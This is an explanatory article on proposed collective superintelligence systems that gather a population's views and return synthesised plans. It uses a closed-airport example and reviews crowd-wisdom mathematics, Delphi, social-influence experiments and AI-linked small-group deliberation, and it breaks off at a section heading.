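# Collective superintelligence that gathers a population's views and returns synthesised ideas

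## What such a system would do

A collective superintelligence of this kind is a proposed system, part human and part machine. It would collect a whole population's views on a question, combine them into ideas that no participant had stated, show those ideas to the same people, and revise them based on their replies. No such system exists, but parts of it do. Researchers have studied the judgment of large groups for more than a century, AI companies now interview tens of thousands of people, and some governments use software to sort public comments. The proposal is to combine such parts into a system far more capable than any group or machine today.

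### The loop

The system would run in a repeated cycle, the loop, with four steps.

1. Gather. The system asks people what they think, in open conversation, and keeps their reasons along with their preferences.
2. Synthesise. It writes something new out of the contributions, such as a plan or a statement.
3. Return. It shows the result to the people whose views went into it.
4. Revise. People object, rate the result or add what they had left out, and the system changes it. Then the next round begins.

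Human coordinators have long done something similar with panels of experts, using the Delphi method, but no coordinator can hold a conversation with a million people. Software is getting closer to doing so. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews that its AI model, Claude, conducted in December 2025 with people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the exact count at 80,508 people in seven days. At that pace, a million interviews would take about three months. According to Anthropic, the interviewing tool also drew themes and telling quotations from the answers, while researchers checked and interpreted the findings. However, all the respondents already used Claude, and a city would also have to consult residents who don't use chatbots.

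### A closed airport, in two rounds

Suppose a city has closed its airport and asks its million residents what to do with the land. Each resident talks with the system for about twenty minutes. Many want cheap housing. Many want a park, and when the system asks why, most say they want to keep the runways, where people have cycled and flown kites since the airport closed. Former airport staff want jobs. Some people want the airport reopened, and others care only that the city doesn't sell the land to a developer.

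The system writes a plan, whereas a poll would report the share of residents behind each wish. The plan puts apartments on the paved apron where aircraft used to park, leaves the runways open, and turns the terminal into a college for the building trades, whose students help build the apartments. The city keeps the land and uses ground rent from the apartments to pay for the park. Each part responds to something residents said, but nobody had proposed having students help build the housing or using ground rent to fund the park.

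The system sends the plan to all one million residents, and some object. Two retired mechanics write that the apron lies over an old fuel store that leaked for years. They hadn't mentioned it in their interviews because nobody had suggested putting homes there. Several thousand people who had asked for housing reject the ground rent because they wanted to own something they could leave to their children.

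So in the second round the system moves the apartments to the old car parks, keeps the apron shut until engineers have tested the soil, and offers a third of the apartments for sale with a cap on the resale price. This version has fewer homes, and the people who want the planes back still object. The system reports how many they are and what they would lose, and the elected council decides.

The mechanics are the best example of why the return step is useful. They would probably never have mentioned the fuel store if asked an open question about the airport's future, but they raised it at once when shown a concrete proposal to build on top of it.

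### What "superintelligence" adds

Nothing described so far requires superhuman ability. The usual definition of a collective superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* gives it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. Bostrom also describes two other forms, which the forum defines in *Speed superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks on a much higher level.

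A system that only planned airports, however brilliantly, would not meet this high standard, and neither do today's large organisations. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, acknowledges that corporations can design every part of a smartphone, because that job breaks into many pieces small enough for one person. But it doubts that ten thousand average physicists working together would have discovered Einstein's theory of general relativity.

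According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, collective superintelligence is strongest at tasks that people can split up and do in parallel. Gathering views is such a task, because a million interviews can run at the same time. It is much less clear that synthesis can be split up this way. Somebody or something has to see that a college could build the housing, and combining a thousand partial summaries does not produce that idea. The loop may therefore need collective ability to gather views and quality of intelligence to synthesise them.

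Adding more people will not by itself supply either. The same summary lists two ways to improve a collective, adding members and organising them better, and recent evidence suggests that organisation matters a great deal. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a large online society of autonomous AI agents. The society failed to beat single leading models at complex reasoning and rarely combined information that different agents held. Most posts got no reply. A million residents would presumably do no better if nobody responded to their comments.

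In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom once excluded companies and the scientific community from superintelligence because "they are not intellects", and he pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The loop would partly answer that objection, since a resident could put a question to the city's pooled opinion and get an answer. The answer might not be good, however. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, he warns that nothing in his definition implies that a more collectively intelligent society is better off, or even wiser.

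### Who is the superintelligence?

People who discuss such systems often conflate two ideas. In the first, the people and machines together are the superintelligence. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence works on this idea when it asks how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever has. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) spells out the underlying assumption that intelligence is spread across people and the things they use, rather than found only in individual brains. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) describes a working design along these lines. Software divides a large group into conversations of a few people each and places an AI agent in every one. The agents carry points between conversations but add no outside information, so the people still do the thinking.

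In the other idea, ordinary people supply the material and a superintelligent AI synthesises it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a thought experiment of this sort. According to *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’* (Confino, 2024), an AI would talk with each person for a couple of hours about their values, accept that it cannot make everybody happy all the time, and work out what it should do for the general good. Altman's sketch includes gathering views and synthesising them, but no step in which people see the result and can object.

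The word "collective" does not distinguish the two, because a superintelligent AI could also be a collective of many minds, with no people in it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They illustrate this standard with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem. They add that one such AI might itself consist of millions of interacting copies.

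A better test of whether the residents are part of the superintelligence is how much ability the system would lose if they left. If they are part of it, the system would lose much of its ability. If the AI is superintelligent by itself, the system would lose only its source of information about what the residents want. In that case, the residents would be checking the work of something more capable than they are, rather than checking one another's work with the AI's help.

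### Right answers and shared decisions

The loop can also serve two purposes, and success means something different for each. One is to answer questions whose correct answer does not depend on what anybody wants. Rosenberg reports a 2023 experiment in which groups of about 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. The average individual was off by 55 per cent. Combining the individual survey answers cut the error to 25 per cent, and people who talked in linked small groups reduced it to 12 per cent. Rosenberg works for Unanimous AI, which sells the method, so the figures need independent confirmation, but it is clear what they measure because someone can count the gumballs.

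Whether a city should prefer homes to open grass is a question of value, so measurement alone cannot settle it. A decision's success depends on whether residents recognise their concerns in it, whether the losing side had a fair hearing, and whether enough people can live with the outcome. Critics and supporters weigh these standards differently, and a high approval score does not prove that a plan has met all of them.

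Real disputes mix questions of fact and value. Whether there is fuel under the apron is a question of fact, which a soil test will settle however residents vote. Whether homes should be rented or owned is mostly a question of value, though it also depends on what each would cost. A system that confuses the two might average people's opinions about contamination, or treat a preference for owning a home as a factual error to be corrected.

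The confusion would matter more as the system improved. Genewein and colleagues consider but do not adopt a stricter definition of superintelligence, under which adding a large group of people to the system makes virtually no difference to its performance. Such a system would have little reason to consult the residents on factual questions, except about things only they had witnessed, but it would still have to ask them what they wanted.

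### How contributions become a text, and replies become training

Aggregation combines inputs by a fixed rule, such as an average or a vote, and creates no new content. Synthesis produces a new statement from many contributions and may include something no contributor wrote. Rosenberg argues that aggregation suits narrow jobs like numerical estimates, forecasts and multiple-choice questions, and that it usually hides the reasons behind a group's preference. The airport case supports both points, because a vote on four listed uses can return only one of the four and would not have revealed that the park's supporters mainly wanted the runways.

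Aggregation still has a major advantage over synthesis because anyone with the ballots can recount them. Two systems could read the same million interviews and write different plans, each defensible line by line, and there would be no equivalent of a recount to show which plan represented the city's views.

A large language model would write the synthesis. Such a model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore summarise, answer and argue in ordinary language. In the return step, the system sends its work to the people, who can respond with ratings, rankings or criticisms. Their feedback can change the plan, as the mechanics' letter did, and it can also change the system that writes the plans.

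Developers bring about the second effect by training on human preferences. They show people pairs of texts, record which text each person prefers, and adjust the language model so that it produces more of what people choose. Because people cannot read every draft, developers usually first train a reward model, a separate program that learns from the recorded choices to predict how much people will like a text and gives it a score. In the common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers one text to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

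P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches certainty as A's lead grows. The formula has no term for who is judging, so a plan that half the city loves and half hates can get the same score as one that everybody is indifferent to. The score also doesn't measure truth. Before the mechanics wrote in, residents might well have given high marks to a plan that put families on land where fuel had leaked.

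### Where people disagree

Proponents want different versions of such a system. Rosenberg argues in VentureBeat that linking people together is a safer path to superintelligence than building an AI and hoping it stays aligned with human values. Others would have a machine work out what humanity wants, either by extrapolating what people would wish if they knew more (Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition) or by blending the values they hold into a whole that each can accept (Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's coherent blended volition). More modest proposals use AI to map public opinion and show the public the map, or to draft statements that a divided group can endorse, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does.

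One objection to handing over the judgment itself is that citizens have to do their own deliberating. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the position of De Liddo and colleagues, who want AI to assist human judgment rather than replace it. AI could keep track of arguments, evidence and unresolved tensions over time, and make the trade-offs easier to see. On that view, the airport system should have laid out the residents' reasons and let them decide on the plan.

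Much of the argument between these camps is about three questions. The first is whether a single plan can represent a million people, since a smoothly written synthesis can omit a minority's concern without most readers noticing.

Repeated rounds may also make people's ideas more similar, because each round gives the whole city the same text to read. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues for this reason that better summaries are not enough and that a group also needs conditions in which diverse ideas can surface. If repeated rounds weaken those conditions, later rounds will mostly collect ideas that earlier rounds sent out.

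It is still unclear whether people can correct a system that argues better than they do. The mechanics succeeded because they had information about the ground that the system lacked. If it had argued fluently but wrongly that the soil was safe, they might have withdrawn their objection, and the system would have counted two more residents in favour.

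## When a crowd is wiser than its members

The case for asking a million people about a matter of fact rests on a few mathematical results, the oldest more than two centuries old. They all depend on conditions, and the loop makes one in particular harder to meet, which is that people's errors are independent, meaning uncorrelated. Residents who talk to the system before it has shown them anything may come close to being independent, but they no longer are once they have all read the same plan.

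### Voting between two answers

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of picking the correct answer and votes independently. If p is greater than one half, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (leaving ties aside), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

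If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its chance of being right is 0.648. That is only a little better than a single voter, but the advantage grows with the number of voters. A majority of eleven such voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

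If each voter is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter, and adding voters makes it worse. Three voters who are each right with probability 0.4 produce a correct majority with probability 0.352. In a city of a million, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right with probability 0.501, but only about 2 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.499.

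The city cannot tell from a vote count whether its residents are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the council had asked them to vote on whether the ground under the airport apron was clean. Hardly anybody had heard of the old fuel store, so most people would reasonably have guessed that the ground was clean, and the two mechanics who knew better would have been heavily outvoted. The other residents would have made the same mistake because they all lacked the same fact, so asking more of them would not have helped.

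### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a number, a group can average instead of voting. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, set out the formula that governs this case, the diversity prediction theorem:

(mean guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − mean guess)²

The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of numbers, so no experiment could refute it.

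Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 130 and 150. Their mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 100, 900 and 2,500, which average 1,100. The squared distances from the mean are 1,600, 400, 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The difference between these averages is 1,100 − 1,000 = 100, which matches the crowd's squared error.

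If everyone then sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, the guesses become 90, 100, 120 and 130. All four people are now closer to the truth, and the average individual error drops from 1,100 to 350. But the mean is still 110, so the group's answer is no more accurate. The variance has dropped from 1,000 to 250, which leaves the group's error at 350 − 250 = 100, as before. The guesses now span 40 instead of 80, so an official who saw only the second set would probably trust the answer more than one who saw only the first.

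Adding disagreement for its own sake can make a crowd less accurate. If the guess of 150 is replaced with 190, the variance more than doubles, to 2,100, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 100 to 400, because the average individual squared error rises by more than the variance. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses the same algebra to show that contact between people makes the group more accurate when it improves individual judgment by more than it reduces variety. Whether that happens in practice is a question for experiments.

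### What shared errors cost

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two assumptions behind the usual statistical account of crowd wisdom. The first is that people are right on average, with no common tendency to guess too high or too low. The second is that their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Even a slight positive correlation reduces the crowd's accuracy more than one might expect.

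Let n people make guesses with the same variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

When ρ = 0, this is σ²/n, which approaches zero as the crowd grows, but when ρ is positive it never falls below ρσ². A correlated crowd is therefore only as accurate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent guessers, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ however many people join.

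| People asked | Worth in independent guessers, correlation 0.1 | Worth in independent guessers, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91.0 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 10 | just under 100 |

Each person's error can be split into a private part and a part that everyone shares, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. Averaging cancels the private parts against one another but leaves the shared part.

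If residents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a million residents can estimate a number about as well as ten people whose errors are unrelated. Going from a hundred residents to a million improves the estimate less than adding one newcomer with unrelated errors would, provided the city gave the newcomer's guess the right weight. For questions of fact, then, a loop that reaches everyone has little advantage over one that reaches a few hundred people, unless the extra people know something different. The mechanics did know something different, but averaging everyone's guesses would have hidden it.

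### Does variety beat ability?

If people who think alike add so little, a group might do better to recruit people who think differently, even if they are less able. Lu Hong and Scott Page famously argued for this in 2004 with a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability".

Their problem solvers work in relay. Each one improves a solution as far as he can, then hands it on. All of them score solutions on the same scale. None always finds the best solution alone, but for any solution short of the best, some kind of solver in the population can improve it. Hong and Page then draw a very large pool of solvers at random, with repeats, and compare two teams of equal size, one made up of the best individual performers in the pool and the other of solvers chosen at random. They prove that, for suitably large teams and pools, the random team does better.

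A diverse team beats a team of the top solvers because a very large pool contains many copies of the single best solver. These copies fill the top team, and they all get stuck in the same places. For example, a planning office of ten copies of one brilliant architect who never thinks about money will produce a beautiful plan that the city can't afford. The extra copies contribute nothing new, so even a mediocre accountant would be more useful than any of them.

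The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that, without its needless technicalities, Hong and Page's theorem amounts to little more than the unsurprising claim that a group containing every kind of solver does better than one solver. She also argued that the computer simulation they published alongside the theorem is unrelated to it and doesn't support the social uses they proposed.

Those uses have spread regardless. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* mentions a brief to the US Supreme Court that relied on the result, and reviewers who used it to argue against expertise. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem against Thompson, dismissing her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it grants that her discussion of random selection matters for theories of democracy. Romaniega (2023) argues that the political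 theorist Hélène Landemore misstated the theorem and misused its assumptions in her argument for democracy.

One can accept the proof and still agree with Thompson about how far it applies. The theorem shows that extra copies of the same member add nothing, but it gives no reason to expect randomly chosen residents to judge soil better than soil engineers. It also assumes that everyone agrees which of two plans is better, but residents who want to own their homes disagree about this with residents who would rather keep rents low.

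In *Making the Difference*, Page traces the benefits of variety in problem solving to what he calls superadditivity, in which people gain by combining different tools. Of the ideas in this literature, this more modest one suits the loop best. For example, the college whose students build the apartments combines the former airport staff's wish for jobs with other people's wish for housing.

### The Delphi method, an early working loop

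Of the methods people have used for decades, the Delphi method is the closest to the loop. RAND, the American research organisation, traces the method to its own work in the late 1940s, when it wanted a systematic way to draw out expert opinion.

1. A facilitator sends the same question to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously.
2. The facilitator summarises the answers, typically by giving the median and the spread, and sometimes adds the reasons that people gave for extreme answers.
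3. The experts read the summary and revise their answers, still in private.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers stop moving much, and then takes the median or mean of the final round as the panel's judgment.

Anonymity lets a junior expert contradict a famous one, and lets the famous one change his mind without losing face. Rowe and Wright (1996) describe structured methods like Delphi as a response to "process loss", the ability that a group wastes through, for example, poor communication. But the experts depend heavily on the facilitator. *The Delphi method*, in the forecasting textbook published by OTexts, points out that the experts never meet, so the facilitator has to pass on any important information one of them holds.

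In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi panels beat statistical groups, where researchers average people's separate answers, in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group.

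The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is fairly strong. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least twelve of fourteen decided studies by luck less than once in a hundred times. The evidence that it beats ordinary discussion is much weaker, because Delphi would win at least five of six decided studies by luck about one time in nine. Counting wins also ignores how large each one was.

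Rowe (2001) complains that researchers test simplified laboratory versions of Delphi, which depart from the ideal in who sits on the panel and what feedback they receive. Some studies find that Delphi works and some don't, but on a harsh reading they tested different techniques. The type of feedback matters for the loop, because an expert who learns only that the median is 40 has much less information than one who also learns why somebody said 90.

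Delphi has all the loop's steps except a full synthesis. Its facilitator condenses what the panel said but doesn't usually invent a plan that no panellist had suggested. Some people have proposed giving the facilitator's job to an AI.

### Showing people the others' answers

Controlled experiments can isolate the return step by changing only what people see before they revise their answers. Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 students each. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row, and the researchers paid them for accuracy but not for agreeing with others.

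Students saw the group's average after each round for two of the questions, every individual's answers so far for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers rotated the questions so that each appeared under all three conditions.

When students could see others' answers, their own answers converged, but the group's error hardly changed, much as in the worked example where everybody moves halfway to the mean. Convergence also left the correct value further from the middle of the guesses. It was about one place further out in the ranking of the 12 guesses than in groups that saw no one else's answers, and in a tightly clustered group it could fall outside the range. The students also became more confident than those who had worked alone. A decision-maker who asked such a group for advice would therefore hear twelve confident people agree, but would have less reason to believe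 them than before they saw each other's answers.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start out biased. People move towards the most common answers, so the guesses cluster around the wrong value and the group appears to agree. The paper proposes using differences in how much people resist influence, instead of counting everyone equally.

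Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result by controlling whose answers each person saw. They put people in online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then revised their answer twice. In the decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. In the centralised groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer.

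The researchers ran 13 trials of each kind, plus eight control groups whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. They measured errors in standard deviations of the first guesses. In the decentralised groups, the error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. The spread of answers shrank from 0.96 to 0.55. In the control groups, the error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68.

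So the groups lost much of their variety and still became more accurate. This was possible because people further from the truth tended to revise their guesses more, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's guess was from the others'. In the example with guesses of 70, 90, 130 and 150, suppose the person who guessed 90 stays put and the other three move halfway to the mean. The guesses become 90, 90, 120 and 130, the mean falls from 110 to 107.5, and the crowd's squared error drops from 100 to about 56. The mean improves because the person closest to the truth doesn't move. If she had also moved halfway, her own guess would have been exactly right at 100, but the mean would have stayed at 110.

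Whether a centralised group became more accurate depended on the central person's first answer. When that answer was on the same side of the group mean as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, a much larger improvement than equal connections produced. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. No one could have picked a reliable central person in advance, because people's accuracy on one kind of question barely correlated with their accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03).

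### Letting people talk in small groups

In both experiments, people exchanged numbers but not reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let participants debate their answers. A speaker on stage asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on an answer to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

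The researchers' main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data, 1,400 people in all. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. But one agreed answer, or the average of two, was no better than the average first guess of the five or ten people involved, so the advantage came from combining several separate debates.

A second chance to think does not explain the improvement after discussion. On questions that nobody had discussed, averaging the second answers reduced error by less than 3 per cent compared with averaging the first. The researchers also tried seven simple rules that groups might have followed, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member, and the real groups did better than all seven. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people and asked how the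 groups had reached agreement, participants gave the highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together.

Discussion made the answers within a group more alike, as in the other experiments. But it drove the groups further apart, so the answers still varied when the researchers averaged across groups. Taking each revised answer from a different group cut the error by a further 26 per cent on average, compared with taking several answers from the same groups. The average answer of five people from five different debates was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium before the discussion.

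The crowd was very large but discussed only four questions, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the effect holds across people than across kinds of question. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) lists three replications in other contexts, published between 2021 and 2024, which help address this limitation.

New human experiments from the same research group also explain how discussion helps. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues, 2026) finds that successful groups break a question into parts. For example, a group asked how many countries lie in the Southern Hemisphere might estimate Africa, South America and Oceania separately and add up the estimates. In an experiment with 240 people, groups told to work this way did better than groups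 told to combine their first guesses. In another with 160 people, the method helped more when people used it together than alone. According to ScienceAlert's *The Reason Groups Make Better Decisions Isn't What You Think*, members took part fairly evenly, so the results didn't depend on one clever person in each group.

The experiment with artificial crowds tested whether the same thing happens when language models talk to each other. Three small models from different companies estimated the number of disks in a jar, discussed it in short messages and agreed on an answer. The average squared error of their agreed answers, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of their first guesses. Models that only saw one another's numbers improved less than models that talked, and groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. This last result supports Hong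 and Page's point about copies, and is a reason for caution about any loop in which a single model interviews everyone and writes every synthesis.

### Why the results differ

The distribution of the guesses explains some of the disagreement. People who estimate an unfamiliar quantity often get its order of magnitude wrong, so most guesses are too low and a few are far too high. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of murders was 198, and the ordinary mean of the students' first guesses was 838. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues judged their crowds by the geometric mean but showed students the ordinary mean because it is easier to understand.

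Most students had guessed too low, and the average they were shown was usually far too high, so it pulled many of them towards the truth. The researchers think this is why the group's error declined slightly among students who saw the average. The decline was too small and uncertain to matter much, but it makes their result more like the gain in decentralised groups than the paper's title suggests.

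Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, singles out centralisation as the key network property governing crowd wisdom. Almaatouq and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because the effect of centralisation depends on how the first guesses are spread. They treat the group's final estimate as a mixture:

final estimate = ω × (one influential person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (everyone's mean)

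Here ω runs from 0, where everyone's guess counts equally, to 1, where one person decides. Suppose the true value is 100, nine people guess 100, and a tenth guesses 10,000. The mean is 1,090. If a randomly chosen leader gets an extra weight of ω = 1/3, the estimate improves to 760 nine times out of ten and worsens to 4,060 the other time. So when a few wild guesses dominate the mean, a leader usually helps, because the leader is usually not one of the people who guessed wildly.

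Their reanalysis of four earlier experiments, with 2,885 people and 687 group estimates, fits the model. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when the first guesses followed a bell curve, and with more centralised influence when a few huge guesses stretched the distribution. But the model measures success by how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth, not by how much closer it is, and the size of the error may matter to a city that gets the tenth outcome. In the example, taking the median gives 100 every time, without a leader.

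What people exchange also matters. Someone who sees only that the average is 838 can decide how far to move towards it, but someone who hears a reason can check it, add to it or find a mistake in it. The small-group debates let people exchange reasons, and in the jar experiment with language models, discussion worked better than exchanging numbers on the same task. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) examines how communication changes a group's estimate, and Almaatouq and colleagues point to follow-up work showing that free discussion sometimes does better than an exchange of numbers and sometimes does worse. A person who dominates a discussion can also have outsized influence on the group, like someone at the centre of a network.

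Rounds of revision after the first seem to add little to individual accuracy. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that the median individual error in one estimation game was 11.9 before people saw one another's answers, 10.0 after the first revision and 9.8 after the second. It also seems to matter little whether people see every answer or only the average. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found comparable gains in accuracy from both in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*.

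### What this means for the return step

A system that writes one plan and sends it to a million people in a city plays the same role as the central participant in Becker's centralised groups. If the plan moves residents towards the truth, their accuracy improves faster than it would through equal conversation. If it moves them away from the truth, they become less accurate, but their growing agreement will look like confirmation. A very capable AI might be right far more consistently than the random participants at the centre of Becker's groups, but most of the accuracy would then come from the AI, and the residents' agreement with it would add little independent evidence.

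Some people also try to distort the crowd's average. In Zurich, Lorenz and colleagues removed four enormous numbers that participants had entered for fun, to see how far they could push the average or how steep a line they could draw. In a city of a million, more than four people will do this, and some will have a stake in the result, such as landowners near the airport when the question affects their property.

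A designer could draw several precautions from these experiments. The system should record what people think before it shows them anything, and should not count later agreement as new evidence. It should return reasons as well as totals. It should also let people discuss the plan in many small groups that stay separate for a while, so that one group's mistake does not spread to the others. Rosenberg's linked groups are less separate, because his AI agents carry points between conversations while people are still talking.

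Complete separation also has a drawback, because knowledge held by only a few people barely affects the result. If a million residents are divided into groups of five, at most two of the 200,000 groups contain a retired mechanic who remembers the fuel leak. Those two groups would hear about it and change their answers, but the average of all 200,000 answers would not noticeably move. For the leak to count, somebody has to notice that two groups know something the rest don't and tell the others, which means a single source again influences all the groups.

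## The case that connected people can become a superintelligence

If only two small groups in a city of 200,000 know about a fuel leak, the city needs a way to get their knowledge to everyone else. Some researchers think good connections between people could also turn a whole population into something like a single mind, more capable than anyone in it.

### The global brain

The oldest form of this idea compares humanity's communication network to a nervous system. In the 1940s, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote about humanity growing together into a global mind, and Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, tried to work out how to build one. He and Ben Goertzel founded a group for researchers on the subject in 1996.

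In this comparison, web pages act as neurons and hold the network's memory, and the links between them act as synapses. When a person thinks of one thing, the brain partly activates whatever is connected to it, which psychologists call spreading activation. People's attention moves along links from page to page in a similar way.

Brains also learn, but links on the early web stayed as their authors had made them. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would change links according to how people used them. Links that many readers followed would grow stronger. If readers often went from one page to a second and then to a third, the network would link the first page directly to the third. Readers looking for answers to their own questions would also leave the memory better organised for the next person.

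On this view, the network would be thinking when it brought together ideas that no person had connected. For example, if readers kept moving between a vet's notes on sick cattle and a chemist's report on old fuel tanks, the network might return both to a doctor who asked about an unexplained rash, even though the two documents share no words. Heylighen sees this as part of a metasystem transition, in which separate systems become parts of a larger one that coordinates them, as single cells did when they formed animals. Goertzel's early work gave software a bigger role, with AI programs running across the internet and reasoning about what people had put there.

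Critics fear that a global brain would make people more alike and easier to monitor. Its defenders reply that it would depend on people's differences, as the accuracy of crowds does. A more basic difficulty is deciding what result would show that the network was thinking, and not just storing and retrieving what people had written. Louis Rosenberg's system is a much smaller version of the idea, but researchers can test it by giving it a question and scoring its answer.

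### Conversations joined by AI agents

Rosenberg calls his method conversational swarm intelligence, and his company also calls it Hyperchat. He took the idea from schools of fish. Each fish senses only its neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so a change of direction quickly crosses the whole school. People can't follow two conversations at once, so AI agents have to provide the overlap. Rosenberg says conversation works best among four to seven people and becomes a series of monologues by ten or twelve.

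Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, describe the current version, which works as follows.

1. Software splits the group at random into rooms of four or five people and puts an AI agent in each room.
2. The agent reads the room's messages and extracts "insights". An insight is a proposed answer, with reasons for or against it and an estimate of how confident the speakers are.
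3. A central program decides where each insight goes. It tracks what every room has already heard, and sends each room the new insight that most challenges its current opinion.
4. The agent in the receiving room raises the point in ordinary conversation. People accept it or argue against it, and their counter-arguments can travel to other rooms in the same way.
5. A language model reads each person's messages and keeps estimating how that person's support divides among the possible answers. When time runs out, the software combines these estimates into a group answer.

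In the basketball study, for example, participants could back either team with a small or a large wager. The software gave the four options values from −2 to +2 and took a weighted mean:

group forecast = −2a − b + c + 2d

Here a and b are the shares of support for a large and a small wager on the first team, and c and d are the shares for a small and a large wager on the second. If the shares are 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent, the forecast is −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the group picks the second team. The researchers counted any forecast between −0.08 and +0.08 as a toss-up.

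The agents carry points further than people could and give each room opposing arguments it has not already heard. They also limit the influence of loud or early speakers. In a single chat room, the first confident suggestion reaches everybody, but here it reaches about five people and then has to win support in other rooms. The central program would probably forward the mechanics' warning about the fuel store, because it is new to almost every room and is a strong argument against building there. The program could spread knowledge that only a few people have, which averaging everyone's views would hide.

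This depends heavily on how the program chooses what to send each room. In the 2023 version, each agent passed its room's leading answers and best reasons to a neighbouring room, so a warning might have stopped at the first room that ignored it. Sending each room whatever most challenges its views should help rare facts spread, but could also make a fringe opinion seem common.

Measuring support from conversation has a weakness too, because people who sound certain may be wrong. The 2026 version also shows participants a live graph of support, which starts with their own room and gradually widens to the whole group to limit herding. But by the end everyone can see what everyone else thinks, and in the Zurich experiment, seeing what others thought made people's answers converge with little gain in accuracy.

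### Gumballs, puzzles and traffic cones

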